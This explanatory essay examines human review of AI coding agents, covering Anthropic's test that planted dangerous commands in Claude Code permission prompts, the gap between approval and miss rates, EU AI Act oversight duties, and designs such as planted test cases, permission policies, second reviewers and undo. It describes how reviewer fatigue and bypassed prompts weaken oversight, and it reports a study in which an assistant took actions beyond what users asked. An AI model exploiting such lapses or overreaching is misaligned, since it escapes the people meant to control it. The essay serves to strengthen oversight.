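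Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of the permission prompts that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can show users before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue or habit.

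The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the figures to argue for replacing most prompts with an automated check. But even if people caught dangerous commands three times as often in their own projects, they would still miss more than half of them.

Vigilance after a mistake may also fade quickly. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. These numbers are small, and across all the tasks an earlier failure made no difference. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't change how often automation bias occurred but made the resulting errors larger, which a miss rate doesn't capture.

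### Why an approval rate is not an error rate

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 per cent. Approval rates this high can be consistent with careful checking. A perfect reviewer in the example would approve 98 per cent of the actions, because 980 of the 1,000 are harmless.

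If an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, a reviewer with an approval rate of 97 per cent refuses 30. Those 30 could include all 20 harmful actions, a miss rate of 0, or none of them, a miss rate of 100 per cent. A rise in the approval rate from 93 to 97 per cent could mean that reviewers are paying less attention or that the agent is proposing fewer harmful actions.

Other evidence does suggest inattention. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to reject something they have read, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. A developer who treats past approvals as a sign of what the user wants could therefore train an agent on approvals the user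 gave only because they were tired.

Approval rates also leave out people who have switched the prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. If the other three-quarters had a miss rate of 0.3 and harmful actions were spread evenly, the overall miss rate would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.475, and 9.5 of the 20 harmful actions would go ahead. (About a third of the participants in the studies by Bogani and colleagues likewise never corrected a concept.)

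### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

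Most of these duties would have applied from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law covers, such as medical devices.

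Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate, so a provider could warn reviewers about automation bias without finding out whether they catch errors. The behavior of the nurses who accepted recommendations they distrusted suggests that a warning may not be enough. The two-person rule comes closer to requiring independent review, but two officers looking at the same blurred photograph can still make the same mistake. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, in an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warn that human oversight can create a false sense of security. They recommend deciding what the oversight is for before choosing who does it, since checking accuracy and checking fairness take different expertise.

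### Planting test cases

The most direct way to measure a miss rate is to plant harmful cases and count how many a reviewer approves, as Anthropic did. Airport security similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

Assessing one reviewer takes many planted cases. A reviewer who misses 14 per cent of harmful actions on average has about a one in twenty chance of catching all 20 in a planted set. Measuring a miss rate of 30 per cent to within 5 percentage points takes over 300 planted cases. An organisation can estimate its reviewers' average miss rate much sooner by pooling their results, but the average hides the weakest reviewers.

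The planted cases also have to resemble real ones. If they are more obvious, the measured miss rate will be too low. Planting 20 cases among the 1,000 actions would nearly double the share that are harmful, which may make reviewers more alert. The extra alertness is a benefit if the organisation keeps planting cases, but it skews the measurement if the organisation tests people for a week and then stops.

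Telling reviewers how they did may help too. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. Everyone received this feedback, so practice may explain the improvement. Participants remained highly confident when they missed a defect.

### Fewer requests, second reviewers and undo buttons

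Sending reviewers fewer requests makes sense if they tire of them, but any filter will also miss some harmful actions. Suppose a filter passes only 100 of the 1,000 actions to the reviewer, including 18 of the 20 harmful ones. The other two go ahead unreviewed, so if the reviewer's miss rate stays at 0.3, the total number of harmful actions let through rises from 6 to 7.4. The filter reduces that total only if the lighter workload brings the miss rate below about 0.22.

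Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action approved 40 per cent of these overreaching actions. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but 60 per cent of the overreaching actions went ahead. This group chose "ask" for most of their rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

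Overreach is sometimes welcome. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 approved one of the seven, a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Their approval rate falls to 32 per cent when that call is excluded. A session of 18 actions is also too short to show much benefit from reducing fatigue. The study is still good evidence that cutting the number of requests doesn't by itself improve the remaining decisions. The case for giving reviewers more information is stronger, because each increase in information reduced unsafe approvals in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, though it also increased false stops.

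A second reviewer is useful to the extent that they catch what the first one misses. In Anthropic's test, the automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers refused only 6 of those. Together they would have missed 110, compared with 116 for the check alone and 910 for the testers alone. Reviewers who don't see each other's verdicts can't be influenced by them, but they may still find the same actions hard to judge. Giving both reviewers the same planted cases can measure how much their misses overlap.

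Making actions reversible limits the harm from a miss, though it doesn't lower the miss rate. Suppose people can undo three-quarters of the harmful actions and notice 80 per cent of those in time. Of the 6 that a single reviewer lets through, people undo 3.6 and 2.4 remain. That is as good as adding a second reviewer under moderate dependence, and it causes no extra false stops. Anthropic uses this reasoning for Claude Code's automatic mode. The agent can edit files inside a project without asking because the user can review the edits later through version control, which records every change.

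A mistake can't be undone until someone notices it, which the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* often failed to do. Some mistakes can't be undone at all, such as sending confidential invoices to an outsider who has already read them. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems make clear whether an action is reversible, so that a reviewer with time to study only a few requests can choose the irreversible ones.
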